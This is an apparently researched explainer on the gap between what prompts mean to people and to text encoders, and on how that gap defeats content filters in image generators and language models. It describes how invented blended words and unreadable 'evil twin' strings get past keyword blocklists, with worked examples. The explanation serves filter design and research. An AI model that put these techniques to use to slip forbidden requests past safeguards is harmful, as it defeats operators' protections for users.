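# The Gap Between Human-Readable Meaning and Encoder Meaning in Content Filtering

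## How a prompt becomes a vector, and where filters read it

A content filter is a program that decides whether a request may reach an AI model or whether the model's output may reach the user. Companies that run image generators use filters to stop sexual, violent or hateful pictures. The filters have to work mostly without human help because there are so many images. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's own products generate 4 billion a week.

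Many filters judge the prompt as the user wrote it, but the image model receives lists of numbers that another network, the text encoder, computes from the prompt. A filter can therefore approve a prompt that looks harmless even though the numbers lead to a picture the operator forbids, or block a prompt over one alarming word when the picture would have been innocent. We can see why by following a short prompt, "a red cube", through a generator.

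### From characters to tokens

A computer stores "a red cube" as ten characters, counting the spaces. Before the encoder can process them, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary is fixed because the encoder holds one learned vector for each entry, but people constantly write words that no fixed list contains. A common solution is byte-pair encoding, a data compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted for machine translation.

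The method starts with single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats. In a toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, the text contains only the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The merges soon produce the symbol "low" and a symbol for "er" at the end of a word. The tokenizer can then represent "lower", which never appears in the text, as "low" plus "er".

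A tokenizer keeps frequent words as single tokens and splits rarer ones into pieces that often mean nothing on their own. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "a red cube", which becomes "a", "red", "cu" and "be". They estimate that the tokenizer of T5, a widely used encoder, splits about 32% of the words in a standard set of image captions. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) show "pelican" split into "pe", "lic" and "an", none of which has anything to do with birds. Any string of familiar characters can be broken into known pieces, so the tokenizer passes even a made-up word to the encoder.

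### From tokens to vectors

The encoder in the early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, is the text half of a model called CLIP. It looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and always works with 77 positions. A start marker goes before the prompt, an end-of-text marker goes after it, and padding fills the rest. If "a red cube" comes to four tokens, that leaves 71 positions of padding. The result is a table of 77 by 768 numbers, or 59,136, whatever the length of the prompt. The encoder cuts off any prompt that runs past the limit, so a filter that reads the whole text of a very long prompt also evaluates words that never reach the image model.

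When a word is first looked up, it has the same vector in every prompt. Attention then adds context. For each token, the network computes weights for the tokens it may draw on, mixes their vectors in those proportions, and uses the mixture to update the token's own vector. CLIP's text encoder does this in 12 successive layers, and each token may draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In "a red cube", the word "red" can therefore affect the vector for "cube", but not the reverse. The end-of-text marker comes after all the words, so it can draw on all of them.

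The end-of-text marker's vector therefore becomes a summary of the prompt. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each token attends to the others and found that the end-of-text marker ranked first for every prompt tested, harmless or adversarial. Several experiments suggest that the image model relies heavily on this summary. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) swapped the end-of-text vectors within 3,000 pairs of prompts, leaving the word vectors in place, and found that the swapped vectors shaped the image more than the words did. *Padding Tone* (2025) removed everything except the end-of-text vector. The score for how well image and prompt match fell only from 0.33 to 0.31 for Stable Diffusion 2, and from 0.34 to 0.30 for the larger SDXL.

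The image model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Each step uses the whole table of vectors, and the prompt influences the picture only through this table.

### What CLIP's training puts into a vector

An encoder's training determines what the numbers in its vectors represent. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. They trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text, to predict which caption belonged to which image in batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Each batch had more than a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 were correct. Training adjusted both encoders so that the vectors of true pairs moved closer together and those of false pairs moved apart.

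This procedure requires a caption's vector to be near its picture's vector and uses no definitions, so two phrases should come out close together when they tend to accompany similar pictures, even if their dictionary meanings differ. The encoder should learn less about words that rarely appear in captions. The collection also leaned towards English, since Radford and colleagues searched for images using mainly words common in English Wikipedia.

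CLIP's training compares only the end-of-text vector with the image, so the other 76 vectors matter only indirectly in training, but Stable Diffusion uses all of them. According to Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, the early versions also pad short prompts by repeating the end-of-text marker, which gives the image model dozens of near-copies of the end-of-text vector. They tested prompts for which the model reproduces a training image. When they blanked out the vectors of the actual words, the picture stayed similar to the original (0.42 on a scale where researchers count anything above 0.5 as a match). When they kept only the word vectors, similarity fell to 0.04. Memorised prompts are an extreme case, but the result suggests that a word may not affect the image mainly through the vector at its own position.

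### Encoders in newer generators

Many later generators use T5 or a general-purpose language model instead of CLIP or alongside it. T5 was trained on text alone, by filling in missing passages. The newer encoders are much larger. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) lists 354 million parameters for a CLIP encoder and 4.7 billion for T5-XXL. The FLUX.1 models combine T5 with CLIP, and FLUX.2 uses language models. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator that uses a language model that also handles images, which its developers chose partly because its language and visual representations already matched. Developers have not settled on one design, and in the comparison in *i1* (2026), encoders from the T5 family beat both a modern CLIP and the language models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) presents image generation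 as a native part of the language model, which probably leaves no clear boundary between encoder and image model.

When an encoder has learned only from text, the image model must learn during its own training what to draw for each vector. Spingarn and colleagues show how much the image model can do with little information from the encoder. They replaced each token's vector with an average of its vectors from unrelated sentences, which removed everything the encoder had computed about the particular prompt and kept only each word's identity and position. Stable Diffusion 3 and two FLUX models still drew pictures about as good and as faithful to the prompt as before, and still distinguished "a white box on a black box" from the reverse. So an encoder may compute a good deal about a sentence that the image model never uses.

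For filtering, then, a vector has no meaning on its own. Here, "encoder meaning" refers to what a text's embedding (the vector or vectors the encoder assigns to it) leads the receiving model to do.

### Measuring how close two texts are

The closeness that CLIP's training adjusts is cosine similarity, and many filters use the same measure. It captures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

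cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

The length |a| of a vector a is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose an encoder used only two numbers per word and assigned (3, 4) to "sparrow", (4, 3) to "robin", (5, 0) to "butterfly" and (4, −3) to "teapot". All four vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product divided by 25. For "sparrow" and "robin", the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For "sparrow" and "butterfly", the similarity is 15/25, or 0.6. For "sparrow" and "teapot", the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is also 0. A filter meant to catch words for birds could compare every incoming word with "sparrow" and flag anything above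 0.8. It would flag "robin" even if nobody had put that word on a list.

Real embeddings behave in a similar way, with hundreds of numbers instead of two. In *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion's encoder to measure how similar two phrases were to the word "nude". "Birthday suit" had a similarity of 0.61, and "formal suit" had 0.13. A blocklist containing "nude" would match neither phrase, and adding "suit" would block both. A similarity threshold of 0.4 separates them. However, the researchers picked these two phrases as an illustration. A threshold that works for them may do badly on thousands of ordinary prompts, and it would need to be reset for another encoder.

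### Where a filter can sit

A filter needs the least computation when it reads the prompt's characters directly. A keyword filter does this by comparing the prompt with a list of forbidden words, without using a model. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) report in *Latent Guard* that the image service Midjourney blocks prompts this way.

A text classifier is a separate model that scores the prompt as safe or unsafe. Unlike a word list, it can take a whole sentence into account. But it has its own tokenizer and training, so its vectors are not the ones that guide image generation. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 used such a classifier.

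An embedding-level filter works inside the protected model, on the vectors the text encoder produces. It might compare them with the vectors of forbidden concepts, as Liu and colleagues do, or pass the end-of-text vector to a small classifier, as Qi and colleagues do. It adds little computation because the encoder has to run anyway. However, the filter works only with generators that share the encoder.

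An output filter checks the finished image. Stable Diffusion's safety checker turns the image into a CLIP vector, measures its cosine similarity to 17 forbidden concepts, and returns a black image if any value is too high. This method doesn't require interpreting the prompt, but it uses the compute to generate an image even when the image is then blocked.

Deployed systems combine several of these. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks requests before they go to the image generator, a second model that checks all text and images entering it, and a final check on the finished image.

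### Three readings of one text

A prompt in such a system has three readings. The human-readable meaning is what a competent reader of the language takes the text to say. The filter's reading, for a word list, is either a match or no match. The third is the encoder meaning, which determines the picture.

The three can differ even when nobody intends harm. Kaplan and colleagues gave a FLUX model a prompt about a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station. Any person would expect an animal, and no filter would object. The model drew a zebra crossing because the bus station had altered the representation of "zebra". Similarly, "a pool by a table" produced a pool table, while "a pool by a chair" produced a swimming pool. The researchers found such spillover between the items in a prompt in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, about 11%, and much of it is how context is supposed to work.

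The difference is only a nuisance when the subject is a zebra, but it leads to two kinds of error when the subject is one the operator restricts. Missed harm occurs when the filter finds nothing wrong and the model produces forbidden content. A list that contains only "nude" would miss "birthday suit", although the phrase means roughly the same thing to people and to the encoder. False alarms occur when the filter blocks a harmless request. The same list would block one of Qi and colleagues' harmless prompts, about bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones", where the word names a colour.

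### Counting the errors

A filter's detection rate is the share of harmful prompts it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Both are needed to judge a filter, since one that flags every prompt has a perfect detection rate.

Suppose a filter scores each prompt from 0 to 1 and flags everything above 0.5. Four harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Five harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The filter flags three of the four harmful prompts (a 75% detection rate) and one of the five harmless ones (a 20% false alarm rate). Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the detection rate to 100% and the false alarm rate to 40%.

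Because both rates change with the threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on it. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The harmful prompts at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five harmless ones, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

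All of these figures depend on whether the person labeling a prompt judges its text, which reflects its human-readable meaning, or the resulting picture, which reflects its encoder meaning. OpenAI has moved towards judging outcomes. In its tests of the stronger Images 2.5 model on prompts written to produce violations, the safeguards blocked 21.9% of prompts, 77% led to safe images, and 1.09% led to unsafe images that the safeguards would not have stopped. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture, the detection rate is about 95%. By the same calculation, it is above 99% for sexual content but only about 78% for the category covering violent and nonviolent wrongdoing.

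The tests included no ordinary prompts, so they don't measure the false alarm rate, which matters a great deal at OpenAI's volume. Suppose there are 4 billion prompts a week, one for each image, and one in a thousand is harmful. A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would stop 3.6 million harmful prompts and miss 400,000. It would also block about 40 million harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve blocked prompts would be harmless.

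## Made-up words that image generators can picture

Some text has no human-readable meaning but still leads an image generator to produce a specific picture. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) drew wide attention to such cases. The paper examined DALL-E 2, an OpenAI generator that encoded prompts with CLIP. When a prompt called for writing in the picture, DALL-E 2 usually drew letters that formed no word in any language.

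### What DALL-E 2 drew

One of their prompts was "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles". The picture contained gibberish text, and they used parts of it as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. They suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that had been interfering with the vegetables. A similar prompt about two whales talking about food produced gibberish that gave pictures of seafood when used as a prompt.

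The bird string was the most reliable. It also produced birds in longer prompts that asked for a cartoon or a painting, although in some styles it produced flying insects. Another string, which Daras and Dimakis took to mean "bugs", produced bugs or pests in about half the images and mostly other animals in the rest. When they joined the two strings with the word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs.

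"Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2" concludes that the image generator seems to have developed a hidden vocabulary. The evidence is thin, as the paper partly acknowledges. The paper prints four strings that worked. Other strings gave random pictures when typed back, and finding robust ones took a lot of experimentation. The paper doesn't report the number of strings tried, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

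### Consistent pictures without a vocabulary

The idea of a hidden vocabulary combines the claim that typing a certain string gives consistent pictures with the claim that the letters DALL-E 2 draws are its own words for the things in the scene. The first can be true without the second, and early critics mostly took that position.

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, repeated the whale prompt and got "Evve waeles", which he thought was either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* (Felton, 2022) reports that Hilton thought Daras and Dimakis had been lucky with their whales, but found that the bird string gave birds every time. The "bugs" string was less stable. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* reports that Hilton got sea creatures and rocks when he added "3D render" to it.

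The AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) argued that the link between the made-up words and the text drawn in DALL-E 2's images was spurious, since the model produced different "secret words" each time. He thought the strings were random, but that a random string could still land in a region of the embedding space that corresponds to a consistent subject. This can happen because the encoder assigns a vector to every string, and the image model draws something for every vector.

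One reason not to dismiss the link entirely is that CLIP can, to a degree, read text in images. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) tested whether the model could match pictures of 20,000 nonsense strings to the same strings typed out, and it succeeded in well over half of cases. So a string drawn in a picture and the same string typed as a prompt are related inside CLIP, though that doesn't make the string a word for "bird".

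### Pieces of Latin bird names

Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offered a more ordinary explanation for the bird string. CLIP's tokenizer splits "Apoploe" into pieces that include "apo" and "plo", which also begin the Latin names of two bird families, Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers). Captions for bird photographs often include Latin names, so the encoder could have learned to associate these pieces with birds and would apply that association to any new word containing them.

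This is more plausible than it may sound because the tokenizer keeps frequent words whole. The separate piece "apo" would therefore occur mainly in rare words, and a larger share of those could be bird names.

*Do AI systems really have their own secret language?*, an article in The Conversation, reports that removing single characters from the gibberish changed the images in specific ways. This also fits the explanation, because deleting one letter can change how the tokenizer splits the whole string, so we should expect some abrupt changes. The article instead treated the observation as a sign that no existing explanation was complete.

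Millière claimed only that shared tokens might account for part of the effect. He had fitted the explanation to a single string after the fact, and there are roughly 250 bird families whose names could overlap with it by chance. A stronger test is to build new words from known pieces and see whether they produce the expected images.

### Two kinds of invented word

Millière made up words that image generators could picture using two methods. The first, which he called macaronic prompting after an old term for text that mixes languages, blends pieces of words that mean the same thing in several languages. "Uccoisegeljaros" combines parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for "birds" (uccelli, oiseaux, Vögel and pájaros), and DALL-E 2 drew birds for it. He made similar blends for rabbits, cliffs, planes and firefighters, among others, and the sample images he printed for them,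 which he had not hand-picked, were highly consistent. Two other blends of the bird words, cut at arbitrary points, also produced birds, so the cuts didn't have to match the tokenizer's.

The second kind, evocative prompting, uses words that only look as if they belong to some category and need not contain a meaningful part of any real word. Invented names in the style of Latin species names produced pictures of organisms. Millière could make the pictures more specific by adding recognisable English, as with "flyosus wingensis", which produced flying insects. "Woldenbüchel" produced what looked like a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" an old Italian town. He also made up names that resemble those of medicines, such as "vacyloraxin".

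These results support the idea that fragments carry meaning. Millière composed the words himself, without taking text from DALL-E 2's pictures, and they worked at least as well as the strings Daras and Dimakis had found. However, the evocative words fit this idea less well. If "Valtorigiano" suggests Italy, the encoder is probably responding to a general pattern of letters rather than to a single fragment with its own meaning.

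In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion embeddings that lay between those of two ordinary nouns and belonged to no word. At the midpoint, the model combined both subjects in at least two of ten images for 62% of the pairs. A point between "armour" and "spider", for example, produced armoured spiders. If a made-up word lands between several words for the same animal, it's not surprising that the model draws that animal. But Matsuhira and colleagues set the vectors directly, so their experiment doesn't show where a typed blend of words would land.

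### Words that did not transfer

Millière tried some of the same words on DALL-E mini, a smaller model with a similar name but a different architecture, tokenizer and training set. Many blends worked on both models. Others did not:

| Made-up word | Built from or resembling | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| farpapmaripterling | words for "butterfly" | butterflies | mushrooms |
| maripofarterling | words for "butterfly" | butterflies | butterflies |
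| voiscellpajaraux | words for "birds" | birds | houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | words for "lizard" | lizards | houses |
| Beaussoncour | a French place name | a historic French town | French portraits |

The two butterfly words share pieces from Italian, Spanish and German (the first also has a French one), but only the second transferred. Millière suggested that the houses might not be simple failures. "Voiscellpajaraux" looks French, and the buildings did too, so DALL-E mini may have responded to the word's overall look while DALL-E 2 responded to its pieces. This is possible, but if birds count as evidence for pieces and houses as evidence for overall appearance, the explanation can fit almost any picture. Millière acknowledged that it was difficult to predict how a given model would respond.

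He published sample images but didn't report what share of his invented words worked or what share of the images showed the intended subject.

### Stock pictures for unknown words

A string may also give consistent pictures because the generator produces a few stock images for anything it doesn't recognise. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) studied this in Midjourney in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. They wrote 130 prompts that the model was unlikely to know, including rare names, corrupted words, web addresses and Finnish words, and generated four images for each. Ten pictures recurred with slight variations. One, which they called "Lady-Birdhead", showed a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

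They then looked for the same pattern in 757,728 images that Midjourney users had generated from short prompts. They found 4,715 clusters of similar-looking images whose prompts had little in common. Common motifs included portraits, usually of women, and animals, especially birds.

If a generator often draws birds for prompts it can't interpret, we can learn little about the bird string from the birds it produced. Midjourney may behave differently from DALL-E 2, and Daras and Dimakis did get different subjects from different strings, which default pictures alone wouldn't explain. But they didn't report how often DALL-E 2 drew birds for other meaningless strings, and without that baseline it's hard to know how surprising their result was.

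Simonen and colleagues also found that known words in a longer prompt tend to override unknown ones. But the bird string still produced a bird when Daras and Dimakis added ordinary English words to the prompt.

### A count of 354 strings

The closest thing to a systematic test is *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026), which used an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to generate 16 images for each of 354 strings. Of the strings, 200 were invented words built from sound clusters that tend to carry a meaning in English, such as "cr-" in "crash" and "crush" or "-oid" in "android". Another 100 were random but pronounceable, 50 were made up only of consonants, and four were words with known visual associations, such as "mushroom".

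Fraser scored each string by the share of its images whose closest match, among all 5,664 images, came from the same string. A score of 1 means that every image's closest match did. The average was 0.37 for the words built from sound clusters, 0.21 for the random pronounceable ones, 0.14 for the consonant strings, and 0.67 for the four known words. Random matching would give a score of about 0.003, so even meaningless strings produced similar images far more often than chance. Scores varied a lot, however, and at least half of the consonant strings scored zero.

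Seven of the words built from sound clusters scored perfectly, and Fraser traced four of them to existing words. For example, "skogum" produced images of forests, and "skog" is Swedish for "forest". Two random strings also scored perfectly, and both turned out to be real words. One was "coxen", as in Coxen's fig parrot, an Australian bird.

Fraser argues that the remaining three, "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix", got their pictures from sound patterns alone. This is hard to accept for "crashax" and "broomix", because Fraser ruled out "crashor" for containing "crash" and "groomus" for containing "groom", and both words would fail the same test. That leaves "snudgeoid", which produced pictures of robots and ends like "android". Whole English words inside the invented ones may also partly explain the group's higher average, since the building blocks allowed many of them.

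Most of the best performers contain a recognisable piece of a known word. One exception is the consonant string "wtxmtb", which also scored a perfect 1, probably through an accident of tokenization, according to Fraser. Including it, 3 of the 150 random strings (2%) had perfect scores. At that rate, someone who tried 200 meaningless strings could expect about four to give very consistent pictures. The rate for DALL-E 2 may have been quite different, but this shows why the number of failed attempts matters.

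### An experiment that would separate the explanations

On balance, the evidence favours the explanation that made-up words work because they contain fragments of known words, rather than because they belong to a hidden vocabulary. Made-up words that DALL-E 2 never drew in its images worked as well as those it did, and many of the most consistent strings in Fraser's test had a traceable source. But nobody has tested the two explanations directly against each other.

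To test whether certain pieces of a made-up word carry its meaning, a researcher could have a generator draw pictures of birds containing writing and collect, say, 200 of the resulting strings by a fixed rule, without discarding any that look unpromising. Each string would need two comparison strings of similar length. One would keep the pieces suspected of carrying the meaning and change the rest, and the other would replace those pieces. The generator would draw the same number of images for every string, and people who couldn't see the prompts would record what each image showed.

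If the generator has a hidden vocabulary, the strings it drew should produce birds more often than either set of comparison strings. If the meaning comes from fragments of the strings, strings that keep the relevant fragments should produce birds about as often as the originals, whether or not the generator ever drew them, and strings without those fragments should produce birds less often. If birds are a default output, all three sets should produce them at about the same rate.

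Daras and Dimakis conjectured that CLIP gives the bird string a vector close to that of "bird", but they couldn't measure this because they had access only to DALL-E 2's outputs. With an openly released generator, a researcher could compare the encoder's vectors for all the strings and test whether those closer to "bird" are more likely to produce pictures of birds.

### Generators with newer encoders

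Daras and Dimakis asked whether Imagen, a Google generator that used a language model instead of CLIP as its encoder, would behave the same way. No published study appears to have answered this by repeating their test on a generator with a newer encoder. Fraser lists FLUX, DALL-E 3 and T5 encoders as untested. The only reported attempt seems to be an anecdote on the blog of Weaviate, a software company. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* reports that DALL-E 3 drew the words "cagama gur gerano" in a picture, then drew a fantasy creature when given those words as a prompt. The post gives no counts or comparison strings.

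Image generators still produce the garbled text that a proper test would need. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 drew it when the prompt called for a newspaper or a blackboard without specifying the words.

Research on ordinary words gives some idea of how image generators might handle made-up ones. Kaplan and colleagues ran prompts through the encoder and then generated images from the vector of one token at a time. Of the three tokens in "pelican" ("pe", "lic" and "an"), only "lic" had a vector that was enough to produce the bird. In 89% of the words and phrases they tested, at least one token could represent the whole. With T5, that token could be anywhere in the word, but with CLIP and Gemma (a language model that also serves as an encoder) it was consistently the last one, which is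 the only token that can use information from all the others.

"Lic" becomes related to pelicans only when the encoder processes it together with its neighbours, so the meaning comes from the combination. Spingarn and colleagues found something similar when they ran their averaging experiment on each token separately. The model then could not distinguish "housework" from "workhouse", since both split into "house" and "work". In most tests, the pictures were still no worse than the normal ones in more than 40% of comparisons. When the averages came only from sentences containing the right word, the figure usually rose above 50%.

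These results suggest that pieces matter in newer generators too, but that much of a word's meaning depends on the encoder having learned which pieces go together. It has not learned this for a made-up word. The effect might therefore be weaker than in DALL-E 2, or a larger encoder might be better at guessing what an unfamiliar word resembles. Neither study tested this, because both left out misspellings and rare words. Spingarn and colleagues excluded them because the generators often failed on them. Newer encoders also have their own tokenizers, so a string that worked with CLIP may break into different pieces.

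### Why a word list misses them

A keyword filter meant to block pictures of birds could list "bird", "birds" and their translations in a dozen languages, but "uccoisegeljaros" would match none of them. The filter has no information about the vector the encoder will compute, so it treats the string like any other unlisted text.

Adding each new string to the blocklist wouldn't help much, because there are about 95 quadrillion possible strings of twelve letters. Blocking fragments would catch more of them but would also block ordinary prompts. For example, the fragment "mari", from "mariposa" (Spanish for "butterfly"), also occurs in "marina", "marigold" and "marinade".

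Daras and Dimakis warned that made-up words could get forbidden requests past lists of banned words, as did Millière. Millière also considered the reverse approach of rejecting any prompt that contains a word missing from a large multilingual dictionary. This would stop nearly all invented words, regardless of why they work, but it would also reject prompts with typos and many proper names.

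## Strings that people cannot read and language models can

"Uccoisegeljaros" replaces a single noun in an image prompt. Language models, which write text by predicting one token after another, can respond sensibly to whole instructions that look like garbage. For example, the chat model Vicuna responds to "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" much as it responds to "Name two ways to aerate soil."

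Researchers produce such strings with automated searches. The strings matter for filtering because a filter, or a person checking its decisions, may treat text as meaningless even though a language model acts on it.

### Measuring whether two prompts do the same thing

After any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. Two prompts are functionally equivalent for that model if they give nearly the same probabilities. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

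D(p\* ‖ p) = average of [log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p)], over replies d that the model gives to p\*

Here p\* is the original prompt, p is the possible replacement, and P(d | p) is the probability of reply d after prompt p. To estimate D, researchers have the model write many replies to the original prompt, then calculate how probable each would have been after the replacement. D is zero only if the two prompts give identical probabilities, and it grows as the replacement makes the original replies less likely.

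Suppose a model answers "Name a garden bird" with "robin" half the time and "sparrow" half the time. After a garbled string, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. After "Name a bird of prey", the model nearly always answers "hawk", so "robin" and "sparrow" each have a probability of 0.01. The divergence is then ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. By this measure, the garbled string is much closer to the original prompt than the readable one is.

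Melamed and colleagues call a string an "evil twin" if people can't understand it but it has a low divergence from an ordinary prompt. The soil string had a divergence of 3.7. For comparison, they showed 100 replies to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the prompt behind them. Its guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had a divergence of 19.4. With natural logarithms, this means that a typical reply to the original prompt was about 40 times less likely with the twin and about 270 million times less likely with the guess. The guess probably had such a high divergence because it left out the request for two methods.

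These results need care because the search selected the twin for a low score on this measure, while GPT-4 was only guessing. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, the twin beat that guess on 92% of 100 prompts, compared with only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Starting from readable words therefore seems to have helped the search a lot. People can also read parts of the soil string, which still contains the English words "aerate soil" and "ways", as well as "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

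The twins often worked on models that weren't used to make them. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins made with Vicuna to Vicuna and other models, and GPT-4 graded how well each reply answered the original prompt. Vicuna got the top grade for 71 twins, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Any of these models can recognise words like "aerate soil", so the twins can work across models without a secret code that the models share.

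### Why the searches end in gibberish

Vicuna's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens, and almost none of them are readable. A search that scores strings only by the model's reply does not select for readability.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, expressed this as a problem of probability. For an answer a and a prompt q:

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)

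The first factor on the right is the probability of the answer given the prompt. The second is the probability of the prompt as a piece of text, which is very low for gibberish. Many earlier searches maximised only the first factor. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues included both and began from a fluent question, they got mostly readable prompts. For the answer "Roger Federer", one result was "who won the world's men singles player in tennis?" The model assigned the right answers only slightly lower probabilities than after the original questions.

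However, adding the second factor to an older search method that began from random tokens still produced gibberish, so the difficulty of searching such a large space must also be part of the explanation. Either way, the unreadability looks mostly like a by-product of how researchers search.

### Facts and arithmetic in unreadable text

If a model can answer questions from a string, that is better evidence that the string conveys meaning than if it only triggers one particular reply, which it might do like a password, without conveying anything. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can answer such questions, using two sets of 100 texts, in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*.

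The first set contained invented facts, such as the launch of a sustainable packaging initiative by a company called EcoGardens. Because the companies and people did not exist, the answers couldn't have come from the models' training. Duan and colleagues turned each statement into unreadable text through a search guided by two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They then gave models this text and a question in plain English, such as which company had launched the initiative.

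A model could answer many of these questions by picking out a name. The second set was therefore simple school arithmetic problems, where it matters which number belongs to which thing. In one, Carly collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The unreadable version begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly".

For comparison, Duan and colleagues also shuffled the words of each original text and inserted junk characters. The table shows the average accuracy of five models that had no part in making the strings, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3:

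| Version of the text | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Unreadable | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled words with junk inserted | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Scores varied widely around the averages. On unreadable arithmetic, the larger Llama 3 model scored 0.75 and Gemma 2 only 0.41. All of these models are now old, and the results don't show whether newer ones read such text better.

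### What the shuffled words explain

The shuffled text contains every word of the original, so accuracy on it shows roughly how well a model can do with keywords alone. On invented facts, models kept 55% of their normal accuracy with shuffled text and 82% with unreadable text. On arithmetic, they kept 31% with shuffled text and 61% with unreadable text. Surviving keywords therefore account for much of the models' accuracy on unreadable text, but not all of it.

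Part of the remainder could come from better word order. The shuffled versions were random, while the search could have found an order that kept related words together. Another part could come from words in other languages. The EcoGardens string contains "nouvelles", French for "new", and "packstoff", which resembles the German for "packaging material". These words are similar to Millière's blends of bird names.

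Duan and colleagues also tried keeping only the most influential 30% to 70% of each arithmetic problem's tokens. Accuracy fell to between 0.06 and 0.25, compared with 0.41 to 0.75 for the same models on the unreadable strings. This comparison is less fair than it seems because, in the example they print, the unreadable string keeps all three numbers but the 70% version has lost the number 14, so nobody could solve it. A better test would keep only the original words from the unreadable string, in their new order.

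The researchers acknowledge that their strings inevitably contain original tokens. When they excluded those tokens from the search, the strings worked much less well.

The plain-English question probably also helps. Duan and colleagues found that a model's internal vectors for the unreadable and original texts became more alike as it processed the question. For example, a question about the total number of arms gives strong clues to how "starfish", "arms" and the numbers are related. The model might recover less from the same string if an unrelated question followed it.

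### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues then tested whether models could learn from such text. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, shortened the instructions and replaced them with unreadable versions, but left the answers readable. They trained three models on this set and compared each with the same model trained on the readable instructions. With GPT-4o as the main judge, the models trained on unreadable instructions won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of comparisons, where 50% means equal quality.

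This suggests that the models understood the instructions, but they could also have learned a lot from the answers. To check, the researchers trained models on the answers with empty instructions. On MixEval, a collection of question-answering tests, the small Llama 3 model scored 0.557 after training on readable instructions, 0.547 on unreadable ones and 0.516 on empty ones, so the unreadable instructions added only about 0.03. For the large Llama 3 model, the three scores were 0.760, 0.748 and 0.631, so the unreadable instructions added about 0.12.

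A second experiment gives clearer evidence. Duan and colleagues trained four models on unreadable arithmetic problems and tested them on new unreadable ones. Average accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on readable problems. The unreadable strings must therefore share something that a model can learn from, even if it learns only to ignore the junk.

### Keywords, fillers and the last token

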